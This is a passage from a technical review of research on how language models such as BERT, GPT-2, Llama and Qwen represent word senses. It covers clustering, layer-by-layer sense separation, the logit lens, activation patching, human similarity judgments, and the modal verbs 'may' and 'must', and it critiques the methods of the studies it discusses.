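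The number of clusters accounts for much of the improvement. Mosolova and colleagues made 14 comparisons that differed only in how this number was chosen, and taking it from Wiktionary gave better results than using the silhouette score in 13 of them. For example, with the retrained vectors and 150 extra sentences per lemma, the result on the development set was 75.7 with Wiktionary's number and 73.8 with the number chosen by silhouette score. Part of the difficulty is therefore working out how many clusters there should be, rather than deciding which occurrences belong together.

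### Reasons for the low scores

These results don't prove that the vectors have no gaps between senses, since the test could penalise clustering even where gaps exist. WordNet's fine distinctions are one possible cause of such a penalty. They can certainly lower the absolute scores, including the ARI of 0.457, because an algorithm is unlikely to find a gap between senses that people confuse.

Fine distinctions alone can't explain why clustering loses to a single cluster. Suppose a word has three labelled senses, two of them nearly identical, and an algorithm separates only the third from the rest. All occurrences of each sense are still together, so recall stays at 1, as it does for the single cluster. Precision is higher because the third sense no longer mixes with the other two. Coarse clusters like these always beat the single cluster on B-cubed, so the algorithms must have lost points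 by splitting occurrences of the same sense across clusters.

Such divisions do more damage to the score when sense frequencies are skewed. In the "bank" example, dividing the common sense in half lowered the score more than isolating the rare sense raised it. Even if the algorithm found a real gap around the two river occurrences, the score would still fall if the eight money occurrences also split by topic.

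The agglomerative method also divides every lemma with three or more occurrences, even if it has only one sense, because the silhouette score requires at least two clusters. If ten occurrences all have the same sense, a single cluster scores 1 in the evaluation, while two equal halves score 0.67. Some loss is unavoidable however the vectors are arranged. X-means can return one cluster, which may be why it came within 0.4 points of the baseline on nouns. But it did worse on verbs, where it tended to form too few clusters.

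Small samples also make senses harder to find. A lemma with twelve occurrences may have only one or two in its rarer sense, and a density-based algorithm can't distinguish so few points from noise. The gain from extra Wikibooks sentences fits this explanation. But Yenicelik and colleagues had hundreds of occurrences per word and found no distinct clusters with default settings, so small samples can't be the whole cause.

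Together, these objections make the comparison with one cluster per lemma a weak test for gaps, but it is a better guide to practical use. Clustering every word in a corpus with these methods will, on average, wrongly split more senses than it correctly separates, at least under B-cubed's weighting of the two errors.

### Where speakers agree

Clustering works much better on words with clearly different uses. For *ShadowSense*, Herman and Jakubíček (2024) had ten people group the uses of 24 ambiguous English words without a list of senses. To save work, the annotators grouped collocations (frequent combinations such as "golf club") and gave the same label to every sentence containing a given collocation. They found about eight senses per word on average. They mostly agreed on which uses of "bark" belonged together, but disagreed about whether golf clubs and cricket clubs share a sense of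 "club".

The scoring gives less weight to such disputed cases. If r is the share of annotators who put two uses in the same group, the pair has a weight of

w = 2 |0.5 − r|

A pair that nine of ten annotators put together has a weight of 0.8, and one on which they split evenly has a weight of 0. Herman and Jakubíček use the weighted pairs to calculate a chance-adjusted Rand score, which is about 0 when everything is in a single cluster.

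Amrami and Goldberg's 2019 substitute-based system scored 0.76, and its score was almost the same when only pairs with at least 75% agreement counted. AdaGram, an extension of word2vec that learns several vectors per word, scored 0.28. An earlier substitute-based system scored slightly below 0 because it found only one sense for most of the words.

The 0.76 is encouraging, but it isn't directly comparable with the 0.457 for BERT's vectors. The researchers picked ambiguous words, and a collocation in the sentence is a strong clue to the sense. Their printed formula also has a smaller denominator than the standard ARI when b and c differ. With that formula, the clustering of "bank" into four, four and two would score 0.47 instead of 0.37. The result does show that a program can recover widely accepted distinctions from BERT's predictions without labels. Herman and Jakubíček didn't cluster BERT's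 vectors for these words, so we don't know whether the vectors would do as well.

People's own groupings are not a perfect standard either. Herman (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Word Sense Shift from Corpus Data*, says that in many cases they are about as good as those of induction algorithms. He advises reading induced senses as patterns in a word's contexts rather than as distinct meanings, since topic, genre and register also shape them.

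A shared task at the 2025 Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) extended this approach to more languages. According to CoNLL's *Robust Word Sense Induction* (2025), participants had to cluster at least 1,500 sentences for each of about 25 words per language, and the organisers ranked systems by the weighted score. The results could have shown how current methods compare on clear cases, but they don't appear to be publicly available. The conference's main proceedings, the Association for Computational Linguistics' *The 29th Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning* (2025), list no overview of the task or descriptions of the competing systems.

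## How sense separation changes from layer to layer

Most of the results so far come from one layer of a model or from a few layers combined. For example, Yenicelik and colleagues clustered vectors from BERT's last layer, and Wiedemann and colleagues joined the vectors from the last four. But attention adds information from the surrounding words in every layer, so two senses of a word may be further apart in one layer than in another.

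### Joining two sentences

Coenen and colleagues measured how far context can move a vector by changing the context on purpose. They took 25,096 pairs of SemCor sentences that use the same word in different senses. In one pair, a man "went to London" in the first sentence, and a man "went prone on his stomach" in the second. For each vector x, they compared its similarity to the centroid of its own sense with its similarity to the centroid of the other sense:

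ratio = cos(x, c_own) / cos(x, c_other)

A ratio below 1 means that the vector is closer to the wrong centroid, which counts as a misclassification.

When BERT-base processed each sentence separately, the average ratio in the last layer was 1.43, and the misclassification rate was 2.43%. Coenen and colleagues then joined the two sentences with "and" and repeated the measurement. The last-layer ratio fell to 1.28, and the misclassification rate rose to 8.23%. The average ratio was lower for joined sentences in every layer. Their trained sense probe reduced the misclassification rate only slightly, to 2.27% for separate sentences and 7.31% for joined ones.

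Both of the original error rates are probably too low, because each centroid is the average of all labelled occurrences of a sense, which seems to include the tested sentence. If a sense has only one labelled occurrence, its centroid is that occurrence's vector, and a misclassification is practically impossible. Joining another sentence to the tested one reduces this advantage, because it changes the vector being tested but not the one in the centroid. Part of the rise from 2.43% to 8.23% could therefore come from how the centroids were computed. A control experiment suggests that this part is small. Coenen and colleagues attached a random sentence instead, which also changes the tested vector, and the ratios stayed the same.

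About 92% of the vectors in joined sentences were still closer to the right centroid, so their conclusion that tokens "indiscriminately absorb meaning from all neighbors" is too strong. The other sentence influences a word's vector, but usually less than the word's own sentence does.

The 2.43% error rate is also far below the same model's 29% in the all-words test. In that test, the classifier chose among all the labelled senses of a word, and the test sentences hadn't contributed to the centroids.

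In a decoder, joining the sentences could move only the vector for the second "went", because later words can't affect earlier vectors, whereas in an encoder every new word can change all the vectors before it. Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, gave RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, sentences one word at a time and recomputed the vectors after each word. They used garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong first interpretation, and unambiguous versions of them. Even the vector for the first word moved differently in the two kinds of sentence. The experiment was about sentence structure rather than word senses, but it shows how much an encoder's vector can depend on later words.

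### Homonyms in 21 models

Coenen and colleagues also ran their centroid classifier on every layer of BERT-base. Accuracy rose steadily from the first layer to the last. The trained probe improved accuracy much more in the early layers than in the last, so the early layers contain sense information that doesn't show up well in the distances between the original embeddings.

Other models follow different patterns. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared 21 models from the BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They selected 100 homonyms with two senses each, had language models write ten sentences for each sense, and had experts check the sentences.

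Ma and colleagues measured angles rather than cosines, because equal steps in cosine correspond to unequal angles. A drop in cosine from 0.99 to 0.98 adds 3.4 degrees, while a drop from 0.50 to 0.49 adds only 0.7. They defined similarity as 90 minus the angle in degrees and calculated a score for each word and layer:

score = (S_same − B_same) − (S_cross − B_cross)

S_same is the average similarity between uses in the same sense, and S_cross is the average between uses in different senses. The baselines B_same and B_cross are the corresponding averages for randomly chosen words from the same sentences. If the money sentences for "bank" all concern finance, random words from them may resemble one another more than they resemble words from the river sentences. Subtracting the baselines removes this effect. A score of 18 means that, after this adjustment, uses in different senses are 18 degrees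 further apart than uses in the same sense.

The table lists the layer with the highest average score for some of the models. The first four are encoders and the rest are decoders.

| Model | Layers | Best layer, English | Score | Best layer, Chinese | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 7 | 18.50 | – | – |
| BERT-large | 24 | 15 | 20.81 | – | – |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 21 | 13.04 | 15 | 1.03 |
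| DeBERTa-v3-large | 24 | 12 | 25.32 | 15 | 6.79 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 9 | 9.57 | 6 | 1.93 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 48 | 15.83 | 29 | 2.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 16.86 | 23 | 6.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 6 | 16.87 | 24 | 6.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 8 | 13.99 | 10 | 6.89 |

In English, the best layer ranges from about a fifth of the way through the larger Llama model to the last layer of GPT-2 XL. The Llama and Qwen scores rise quickly in the early layers and then fall, although Llama's have a second, smaller peak later. Marques and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues found a similar depth for Llama-2, with information about word meaning peaking around layers 6 to 8 of 32 on the Word-in-Context test.

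The best layer can also depend on the language. For Llama-3.2-3B, it is layer 6 in English and layer 23 in Chinese. Ma and colleagues describe Llama's Chinese scores as peaking in the lower to middle layers and then levelling off, but the maxima in their table are in late layers. If the scores are nearly level across many layers, it matters little which layer scores highest.

DeBERTa-v3-large has the highest English score, although the larger Llama model has about 18 times as many parameters. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence for the strength of encoders. An encoder has an advantage in this test because it can also use context after the homonym. But RoBERTa-large, also an encoder, scores below the Llama and Qwen models, so access to later context can't be the only reason for the differences.

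Some of the separation comes from grammar. Half of the homonyms have senses in different parts of speech, such as "fly" for the insect and for moving through the air. These words scored higher in almost every comparison. For English, this advantage was clearest in an earlier layer than the one with the best overall score, except in BERT-base. The early rise in the curves may therefore partly reflect the difference between nouns and verbs.

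### A smaller angle with the same neighbours

Coenen and colleagues found that the last layer of BERT-base was best at separating senses, while Ma and colleagues found that layer 7 of 12 was best. The tests used different words and senses, but differences in how they measured separation may also explain some of the disagreement.

Suppose two uses of a word in the same sense are 30 degrees apart on average, and two uses in different senses are 50 degrees apart. If the baselines are equal, the score is 20. If a later layer halves every angle, the averages become 15 and 25, and the score falls to 10. But each use still has the same nearest neighbours, so a nearest-neighbour classifier would be just as accurate.

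The adjustment for anisotropy doesn't prevent this. The two baselines enter the score with opposite signs, so they cancel out if they are equal. Subtracting them removes a difference in topic between the two sets of sentences, but it doesn't correct for a layer in which all vectors lie closer together. The late decline in Llama and Qwen could therefore be partly a change of scale. To find out, researchers would need to run a classifier on the same homonyms in every layer.

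In a 2024 study of ambiguous Spanish nouns, Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott wrote minimal pairs, sentences that differ as little as possible, and collected human ratings of how related the two uses of each noun were. According to Marques and colleagues, the researchers then correlated these ratings with the cosine distances in each layer of several encoders from the BERT family. Scott and colleagues report that the way the distances changed across layers depended on the model's architecture and size. Because most of the sentence stays constant in a minimal pair, less of the distance can come from unrelated differences in wording.

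### Two uses of a word in three decoders

Scott and colleagues studied three decoders: GPT-2-Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). For each model, they used 156 to 167 pairs for homonyms and 86 to 94 for words that have gained a newer, related sense, such as "mouse" for the computer device. A language model drafted most of the sentences, and the researchers edited them.

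They measured the cosine distance between the two vectors for the ambiguous word. The table gives the results for homonyms, as means for GPT-2 and medians for the other models. The last row is a control.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Small | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.483 | 0.546 | 0.482 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, reordered sentences | 0.113 | 0.223 | 0.190 |

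In all three models, the distance rises and then partly falls. Words like "mouse" show the same pattern. The size of the fall depends on where the middle layers end, and Scott and colleagues set these boundaries after looking at early results. In Qwen, the decline stops before the last layer, which has a distance of 0.50.

The control pairs are sentences such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", where "cat" has the same sense but a different position and grammatical role. The homonym pairs have larger distances than the control pairs in all 28 of Llama's layers. Scott and colleagues conclude that the effects come from word meaning rather than position in the sentence.

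This control isn't strict enough to support that conclusion. The reordered sentences contain exactly the same words, whereas the two sentences for a homonym have mostly different words. Scott and colleagues didn't measure pairs of sentences that use "bank" in the same financial sense but share few other words, and those might also produce a large distance.

Distance also peaks in the middle layers for the reordered sentences, even though the sense never changes. Subtracting their medians from those for homonyms leaves a distance of 0.37 in the early layers, 0.32 in the middle and 0.29 in the late layers. The middle peak in Llama may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to context in those layers. The adjusted figures fit better with those of Ma and colleagues, who did compare same-sense pairs and found that the sixth layer of this model was best.

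### The logit lens

Scott and colleagues also wanted to know how much the two uses differed in their effect on the next word. A decoder computes its prediction by multiplying the vector from the last layer by a matrix W, which produces one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the vector h_l from an earlier layer l:

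p_l = softmax(W h_l)

The result is an estimate of what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. To compare the predictions P and Q for the two uses, Scott and colleagues calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P, Q) = Σ_i P_i log(P_i / Q_i)

The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical. If only two next words were possible, and their probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 after one use of "bank" and 0.1 and 0.9 after the other, the divergence would be 1.76.

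In GPT-2, the mean divergence for homonyms was 2.1 in the early layers, 10.7 in the middle layers and 16.5 in the late layers. Some values for the other two models were too large to compute, so Scott and colleagues ranked them on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen's median rank rose from 0.14 in the early layers to 0.53 in the middle layers and 0.89 in the late layers. The predictions became more different in the late layers, where the cosine distance was shrinking.

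They write that the predictions differ most in the layers where the vectors are closest, but in GPT-2 and Qwen the vectors are closer in the early layers. Some increase in divergence is also expected for any pair of sentences that lead to different predictions. The matrix W is suited to vectors from the last layer and can work poorly on those from earlier layers.

The length of the vectors may exaggerate the increase further. Decoders like these rescale the final vector before they apply W, but Scott and colleagues don't mention this step in their description of the logit lens. Without it, longer vectors lead to more extreme predictions, and vectors in these models tend to grow longer from layer to layer. Suppose there are two possible next words, with logits of (1, 0) after one use and (0, 1) after the other. The divergence is 0.46. If both vectors become ten times as long, the logits become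 (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the divergence rises to 10, although the cosine distance hasn't changed.

The GPT-2 figures support this suspicion. A divergence of 16.5 means that a word predicted after one use is typically about 14 million times less likely after the other. Real predictions after two uses of "bank" are unlikely to differ that much.

### Clues that come after the word

Scott and colleagues state that they took the vectors at the position of the ambiguous word, so later words can't affect those vectors. Yet one of their pairs is "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", which their list marks as used with all three models. The sentences are identical up to and including "pen", so the cosine distance and the KL divergence must both be zero.

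This pair should not have passed their selection test, which required a divergence above 0.5 between the next-word predictions. The pair "They have a cast for acting" and "They have a cast for healing" has the same problem. Either they took the predictions for this test from a later position than the one used in the main measurements, such as the end of the sentence, or the description or the list contains a mistake.

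A few pairs with a distance of zero would hardly change a median over 160 pairs, but a milder form of the problem affects other pairs. One sentence for "bank" is "The bank of the river was muddy", and another begins "I need to go to the bank". Only "The" precedes "bank" in the first sentence, so the vector for "bank" there can't contain information about the river. Much of the distance between the two vectors must come from how the sentences begin. The openings also affect the predictions, because "of" is more likely to follow "The bank" than "I need to go to the bank".

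The reported distances therefore combine sense with position, grammar and wording. The pattern across layers may still hold, but it is weaker evidence of how the models progressively separate senses. A cleaner test would put the clue before the word in every sentence, as in "the muddy bank" and "the merchant bank", and include sentence pairs in which the word has the same sense.

### Activation patching

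In activation patching, researchers copy a vector from one run of a model into another and observe how the output changes. Scott and colleagues used pairs of sentences with the ambiguous word in the same position. In most pairs, the text before the word differs, as in "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money".

1. Run the model on one sentence and save the vector for "bank" from one layer.
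2. Run it on the other sentence, but replace the vector for "bank" in that layer with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish their computation, and compare the prediction with that for the first sentence.

One test replaced a word's vector with one from another sentence, then counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those for that other sentence. For homonyms in Qwen, the overlap was about 24% after swaps in the early layers, 66–69% in the middle layers and 95% in the late layers. GPT-2 and Llama showed similar increases, both reaching 95–97% in the late layers.

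Most of the late result follows from how a decoder works, though Scott and colleagues regard it as causal evidence that the vectors still contain the distinction between senses. After the last layer, the model computes its next-word prediction from the vector at the current position alone, so swapping that vector for another transfers the whole prediction, whatever the two vectors represent. One layer earlier, the rest of the sentence can affect the vector only once more, so even swapping the vector for "bank" with the one for "Tuesday" would transfer the prediction almost completely.

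This argument assumes that the prediction comes from the same position as the swapped vector, and the results imply that it does. If Scott and colleagues had taken the prediction from the end of a longer sentence, the overlap would have been low in the late layers, because few attention steps would remain after a swap at "bank" to carry the change to later words.

The late swaps confirm that two vectors with a fairly high cosine similarity can lead to different predictions, but the overlap after early swaps had already shown that the predictions differed. Early vectors contain little context, so replacing one changes little, and the overlap afterward is roughly what the two predictions share without a swap.

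The middle layers are more informative. An overlap of two thirds in Qwen means that the ambiguous word's vector already contains much of the context needed to predict the next word, with up to half of the layers remaining. But that context may be something other than the word's sense, such as its part of speech. In one pair, "arm" is a noun in "She broke her arm playing soccer" and a verb in "They decided to arm the guards", and that difference is enough to change which words can follow.

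In a third experiment, Scott and colleagues set the activations of single layers to zero and measured how much of the difference between the two uses remained in later layers. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing an early layer removed nearly all of the difference in both the vectors and the predictions. In Llama, the cosine distance fell by at most about 14%, while the difference between the predictions almost disappeared. Scott and colleagues could not find a feature of the architecture that explains this. Setting activations to zero also removes grammatical and other information, so the losses aren't specific to senses.

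### Why late layers might bring senses together

One possible reason for the late decline is that a decoder uses its final vector at "bank" to predict the next word, so that vector no longer needs to represent "bank" itself. In both "the muddy bank" and "the merchant bank", the next word could be "was", "and" or "of". If the late layers move both vectors towards these words, the vectors will become more similar, even if they were far apart in earlier layers. The extreme coordinates that Macocco and colleagues linked to frequent words would add to this effect.

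BERT, by contrast, is trained to recover hidden words at their own positions, so its last layers should shift less from representing the current word to predicting the next one. This fits the steady rise in accuracy that Coenen and colleagues found. Marques and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Skean and colleagues, which found that the training task largely determines whether the most useful vectors are concentrated in a network's middle layers or spread more evenly across all of them.

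The explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. GPT-2 XL also predicts the next word, but its best layer for English homonyms is the last. The Llama scores begin to fall after about a fifth of the layers, which seems early for a change that depends on the final prediction. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing pairs whose likely next words are similar with pairs whose likely next words differ. If the explanation is right, only the pairs with similar next words should move together in the late layers.

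### Stated ratings and distances

The vectors from a model's late layers can be a poor guide to its answers about word meaning. In *Lost in Disambiguation*, Capone, Auriemma and colleagues (2024) tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral on 236 sentence pairs, covering 35 words, from a dataset by Haber and Poesio. Each model explained how similar the two uses of a word were, then rated their similarity from 1 to 100. Capone and colleagues compared these ratings with human ratings and with the cosine similarity of the word's two vectors.

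| Model | Model's rating and human rating | Cosine and human rating | Model's rating and cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.404 | −0.020 | 0.042 |
| Gemma | 0.446 | 0.001 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3 | 0.616 | 0.110 | 0.118 |

By rank correlation, the ratings agree moderately with people's ratings, but neither set correlates significantly with the last-layer cosines. Averaging the last four layers gave similar results. Random tokens had an average cosine of only 0.137 in Mistral's last layer, compared with 0.746 in Gemma's, so anisotropy can't be the whole explanation.

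Scott and colleagues suggest that the late decline in distance explains this mismatch. That is plausible, but Capone and colleagues didn't examine any middle layers, so nobody knows whether the correlations would be higher there. In the Llama model that Scott and colleagues studied, the distance fell from 0.55 to 0.48, which seems too small a decline to eliminate a strong correlation on its own.

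The way Capone and colleagues obtained the vectors may have contributed. They had each model repeat both sentences at the start of its answer and used the vectors from the repetition. This lets the vectors reflect clues that come after the word, because the complete original sentences are already in the preceding text. But when a model copies a sentence, it mainly uses the late-layer vector at "bank" to predict the next word of that sentence. The other sentence, in which "bank" may have a different sense, can also affect the vector, much as in the joined sentences of Coenen and colleagues.

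The ratings are also imperfect. When Capone and colleagues asked for the rating before the explanation, the models tended to give every pair the same number.

Other kinds of behaviour match the vectors better. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17.5 million responses from eight instruction-trained models, using a vocabulary of 5,000 words. The models chose the most similar words in one task and produced free associations in another. The choices matched the similarities between the models' internal vectors substantially better than the associations did, which shows that the strength of the match depends on the task. The experiment compared different words rather than senses of one word, so it doesn't contradict Capone and colleagues.

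### Choosing a layer

A result from one layer doesn't hold for the whole model. For English homonyms, GPT-2 XL separates senses best at its last layer, but Llama-3.1-8B peaks 26 layers before its last, so a comparison of last layers would measure only GPT-2 XL at its best. Researchers comparing models should therefore measure every layer. If they report only the best layer, they should choose it using different words from those in the final test, because the highest of 32 scores is probably partly luck.

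How separated senses appear depends as much on the measure as on the layer. Average distances can shrink while nearest neighbours stay the same, so papers that report distances by layer should also report a classifier's accuracy for each layer. Scott and colleagues recommend middle layers for search and clustering, but they didn't test either use. Ma and colleagues' results for Llama favour even earlier layers in English.

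Choosing a better layer may not be enough to make clustering work. Even in the best layer of BERT-large, the agglomerative clusters of Mosolova and colleagues scored lower than putting all of a lemma's uses in one cluster. Earlier studies of BERT are therefore unlikely to have missed a layer with the gaps that such algorithms need. Decoders may differ, since their sense separation changes more between layers, but the layer-by-layer studies measured only distances between uses and didn't look for gaps.

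## Where sense clusters blur

Clusters can fail to match a word's senses for two reasons. Some senses are close in meaning, so the vectors for their occurrences may also be close together. Occurrences can also group by something other than sense, such as grammar or topic. Both lower a clustering score, but only the second is clearly a problem with the vectors, because when people see little difference between two senses, it may be accurate for their vectors to overlap.

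### Discrete and graded senses

A clustering score counts every mismatch with the dictionary as an error, which assumes that the dictionary's senses are the correct ones. Kilgarriff rejected this assumption in *I don't believe in word senses* (1997). He argued that the basic objects are the individual uses of a word in a corpus, and that a sense is a cluster of such uses. In his view, the clusters depend on the purpose of the grouping, and without a purpose there are no senses. In *What is word sense disambiguation good for?*, he also pointed out that dictionaries very often give different sets of senses for the same word. For instance, a translator into French has to distinguish a river that flows into the sea (*fleuve*) from one that flows into another river (*rivière*), but an English dictionary doesn't need to.

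In 2009, Erk and McCarthy kept the dictionary's list of senses but dropped the rule that each occurrence has exactly one. In their graded sense assignment, every listed sense applies to an occurrence to some degree. In "the newspaper was sued over the story", the "firm" sense might apply fully and the "publication" sense partly.

Trott and Bergen's (2023) hybrid account combines separate senses with a continuous space of meaning. On this view, two uses of a word can be close together in that space and still belong to different senses.

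Researchers can ask people how related two senses of a word are, then check whether a model's vectors are closer for senses that people rate as more related, though the vectors can't establish how people store meanings.

### Senses arranged on a canvas

Nair and colleagues had 105 students arrange the WordNet senses of a word on a two-dimensional canvas, with related senses close together. The students saw a definition and an example sentence for each sense. The experiment covered 32 nouns and verbs, and each student arranged the senses of 14 of them. The researchers divided each student's distances for a word by the largest of those distances, then averaged over students.

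The comparison used cosine distances between BERT-base centroids for the same senses, computed from SemCor. The rank correlation between people's judgments and BERT's distances was 0.565, while randomly generated placements gave 0.062. The correlation was higher for verbs (0.623) than for nouns (0.487). It was lowest, at 0.345, for words whose occurrences are spread fairly evenly over several senses.

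Nair and colleagues also labelled each pair of senses as homonymous or polysemous, using their own judgment because WordNet doesn't mark this distinction. Homonymous pairs were further apart than polysemous pairs, both on the canvas and in BERT's space. For "table", the furniture sense was closer to the sense of a table set for a meal than either was to the data sense.

The rescaling probably made this difference look smaller on the canvas. Even when all the senses of a word are related, the two least related ones get a distance of 1 from each student, the same as an unrelated pair. People may therefore distinguish homonyms from polysemes more sharply than the data show.

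Classifiers that Nair and colleagues trained on the vectors also separated homonymous pairs much better than polysemous ones, with average F1 scores of 0.992 and 0.752. Every sense in this test had at least ten labelled occurrences, so a lack of examples probably doesn't fully explain the gap. For the verb "cover", whose senses are all related, occurrences of the same sense were closer together than others, but all the senses overlapped except a metaphorical one.

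The classifiers' mistakes matched people's judgments better than cosine distances did. For the 20 words with enough data, the correlation with people's judgments was 0.649 for how often a classifier confused two senses and 0.518 for cosine distance. This comparison may be unfair, because the confusion figure used every entry in the tables, apparently including each sense paired with itself. A sense almost automatically counts as most like itself in both the human judgments and the classifier results, which would raise the correlation.

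### Chicken, newspaper and beer

In regular polysemy, many words alternate between senses in the same way. "Chicken" and "lamb" can both mean an animal or its meat, and "glass" and "bottle" can both mean a container or what it holds. In *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, Haber and Poesio (2021) tested 28 such nouns, covering ten types of alternation.

They wrote short sentences with the noun as the subject, two for each sense. For the physical sense of "newspaper", one sentence has the paper lying on a kitchen table and the other has it getting wet in the rain. Online participants rated how similar the noun's meaning was in pairs of sentences, from 0 to 1. Other participants judged sentences that combined both senses, like "The newspaper fired its editor and got wet from the rain". Some of the nouns also have an unrelated meaning, such as "magazine" for a storage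 place, which allowed a comparison with homonyms.

| Measure | Same sense | Related senses | Unrelated senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated similarity | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Acceptability of the combined sentence | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Cosine similarity, BERT-large | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

(The same-sense figures are for the polysemous pairs, and the cosines use the sum of BERT's last four layers.)

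BERT-large's cosines cover a narrower range than people's ratings, but in both, related senses are much closer to "same sense" than to "unrelated". They lie 22% of the way from "same sense" to "unrelated" in the ratings and about 17% of the way in BERT-large.

Across all pairs, the correlation between BERT-large's cosines and the similarity ratings was 0.69. In an earlier study, Haber and Poesio had found only 0.21 with BERT-base. They attribute the increase partly to the homonyms, which add pairs with very low ratings. A model can get a fairly high correlation just by separating unrelated meanings from the rest. A stricter test is to compute the correlation separately for each word, which shows whether the senses people judge to be similar are also close in BERT. The average was 0.49, not much below the 0.54 between the two kinds of human judgment, although few of these correlations were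 significant because each word has only a few pairs of senses.

Haber and Poesio then clustered BERT-large's vectors with Ward's method, a form of agglomerative clustering that always makes the merger that adds least to the spread within clusters. The clusters were consistently good for the alternations between animal and meat, food and event ("lunch"), and process and result ("construction"), but consistently wrong when the name of a drink stood for its container, as with "beer" for a bottle of beer.

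For "newspaper", the firm and the physical object formed separate groups, but the sentences about the newspaper's content were divided between them. For "magazine", those three senses and a fourth, the storage place, each formed their own group. The split in "newspaper" may be due to a single unusual sentence, since each sense had only two sentences.

The clustering scores are also optimistic, because Haber and Poesio chose the cut-off that best matched the senses. Even with that cut-off, they got between 3.5 and 4.2 clusters per word on average, instead of the three the senses would require. They call the analysis tentative.

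Vocabulary may explain some of the differences between types, though Haber and Poesio didn't test this. Sentences about live and cooked chickens usually contain different kinds of words, such as "pecked" and "marinated", but a sentence about a bottle of beer can be nearly the same as one about the beer in it.

The comparison excludes GPT-2 because every sentence begins with "The" and the noun, so a decoder has no earlier context to separate the noun's uses.

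How close related senses are also depends on the kind of polysemy. In 2021, Trott and Bergen collected similarity judgments for 112 ambiguous words. Their ratings for related senses were spread almost evenly over the scale, whereas most of Haber and Poesio's were high. Haber and Poesio suggest that this is because many of Trott and Bergen's words have metaphorical senses. Some of Trott and Bergen's sentences also contain compounds such as "traffic cone", which make the sense explicit.

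### Words that can and can't be partitioned

An average similarity can't show whether a word's uses divide into groups. Suppose a word has four uses, two in each of two senses. People might rate the two same-sense pairs at 1 and the other four pairs at 0.1, for an average of 0.4. Another word with four uses might have all six pairs rated at 0.4, which gives the same average even though its uses don't divide into senses.

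In *Let's Play Mono-Poly* (2021), Garí Soler and Apidianaki argue that BERT can reveal how polysemous a word is and how well its uses can be divided into senses. Yenicelik and colleagues found single-sense words whose embeddings are widely scattered, so the spread of a word's embeddings alone is a weak clue to either property.

*What do you mean, BERT?* (Mickus, Paperno and colleagues, 2019) used a version of the silhouette score to measure how well the last-layer BERT-large vector for each occurrence of a word fitted with the vectors for its other occurrences. Occurrences of words with one sense fitted better, but by only 0.236 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, an occurrence of a word with one sense would score higher than one of an ambiguous word about 57% of the time. The difference could be larger if the scores were averaged over many occurrences of each word.

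### "May" and "must"

"Alex must be at school" can mean that Alex is obliged to be there, or that the speaker has inferred that he is there. Linguists call obligation, permission and ability the root sense of a modal verb, and knowledge and belief its epistemic sense. These senses should be hard to separate, because neither refers to anything one can point to and the same sentence can have either.

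Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, tested "may" and "must" in seven models. They computed a centroid for each sense from four-fifths of the labelled sentences, then assigned each remaining sentence to the sense whose centroid had the highest cosine similarity to it. The table shows the percentage of "must" sentences classified correctly, with the root sense first and the epistemic sense second.

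| Sentences | RoBERTa | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament and subtitles, no context | 95 / 87 | 98 / 19 | 99 / 8 |
| Parents and children, no context | 86 / 86 | 64 / 58 | 80 / 26 |
| Parents and children, with earlier utterances | 89 / 96 | 79 / 77 | 69 / 75 |
| Constructed, with a context sentence | 93 / 95 | 93 / 93 | 97 / 97 |

RoBERTa separates the senses well in every set, so abstract, related senses don't always blur. It is an encoder, so it can use the words after the modal, and "must be" or "must have" is often a clue to the epistemic sense. But in the constructed sentences, the clause containing the modal is the same for both senses, so that clause's grammar can't explain the high scores. The verb that introduces the clause does vary, which may help the models. Four much smaller models, trained on about five million words of either speech to children or Wikipedia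 text, scored between 38% and 74% on the constructed sentences, where guessing would give 50%.

Without context, the two larger decoders are strongly biased towards one sense of each word. On the parliament and subtitle sentences, GPT-2 assigns almost every "must" to the root sense. For "may", it favours the epistemic sense, classifying 99% of epistemic uses correctly but only 26% of root uses. Başar and colleagues conclude that without context the models favour the more frequent sense, since in American English corpora about 84% of uses of "must" are root and 83% of uses of "may" are epistemic.

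However, frequency shouldn't directly affect a test in which each sense has one centroid. The bias could come from sentences that begin with the modal. Permission questions often start with "May I", and subtitles contain fragments such as "Must be the wind". Timkey and van Schijndel's work on rogue dimensions indicates that the first token in GPT-2's input can have a vector with extreme coordinates. If these vectors are also much longer than the others, a few of them would dominate the average. The root centroid for "may" would then mostly represent "May I", and other root uses would be closer to the epistemic centroid.

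This would also explain why the bias weakens when other utterances come before the modal, and why RoBERTa, whose input always begins with a special marker, doesn't have it. Scaling all vectors to the same length before averaging would be a simple test. The frequency account does have independent support from the constructed sentences, where the larger models predicted epistemic "may" and root "must" more easily than the alternatives.

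### "Just"

"Just" is harder still. Sheffield, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Is It JUST Semantics?*, studied four closely related uses.

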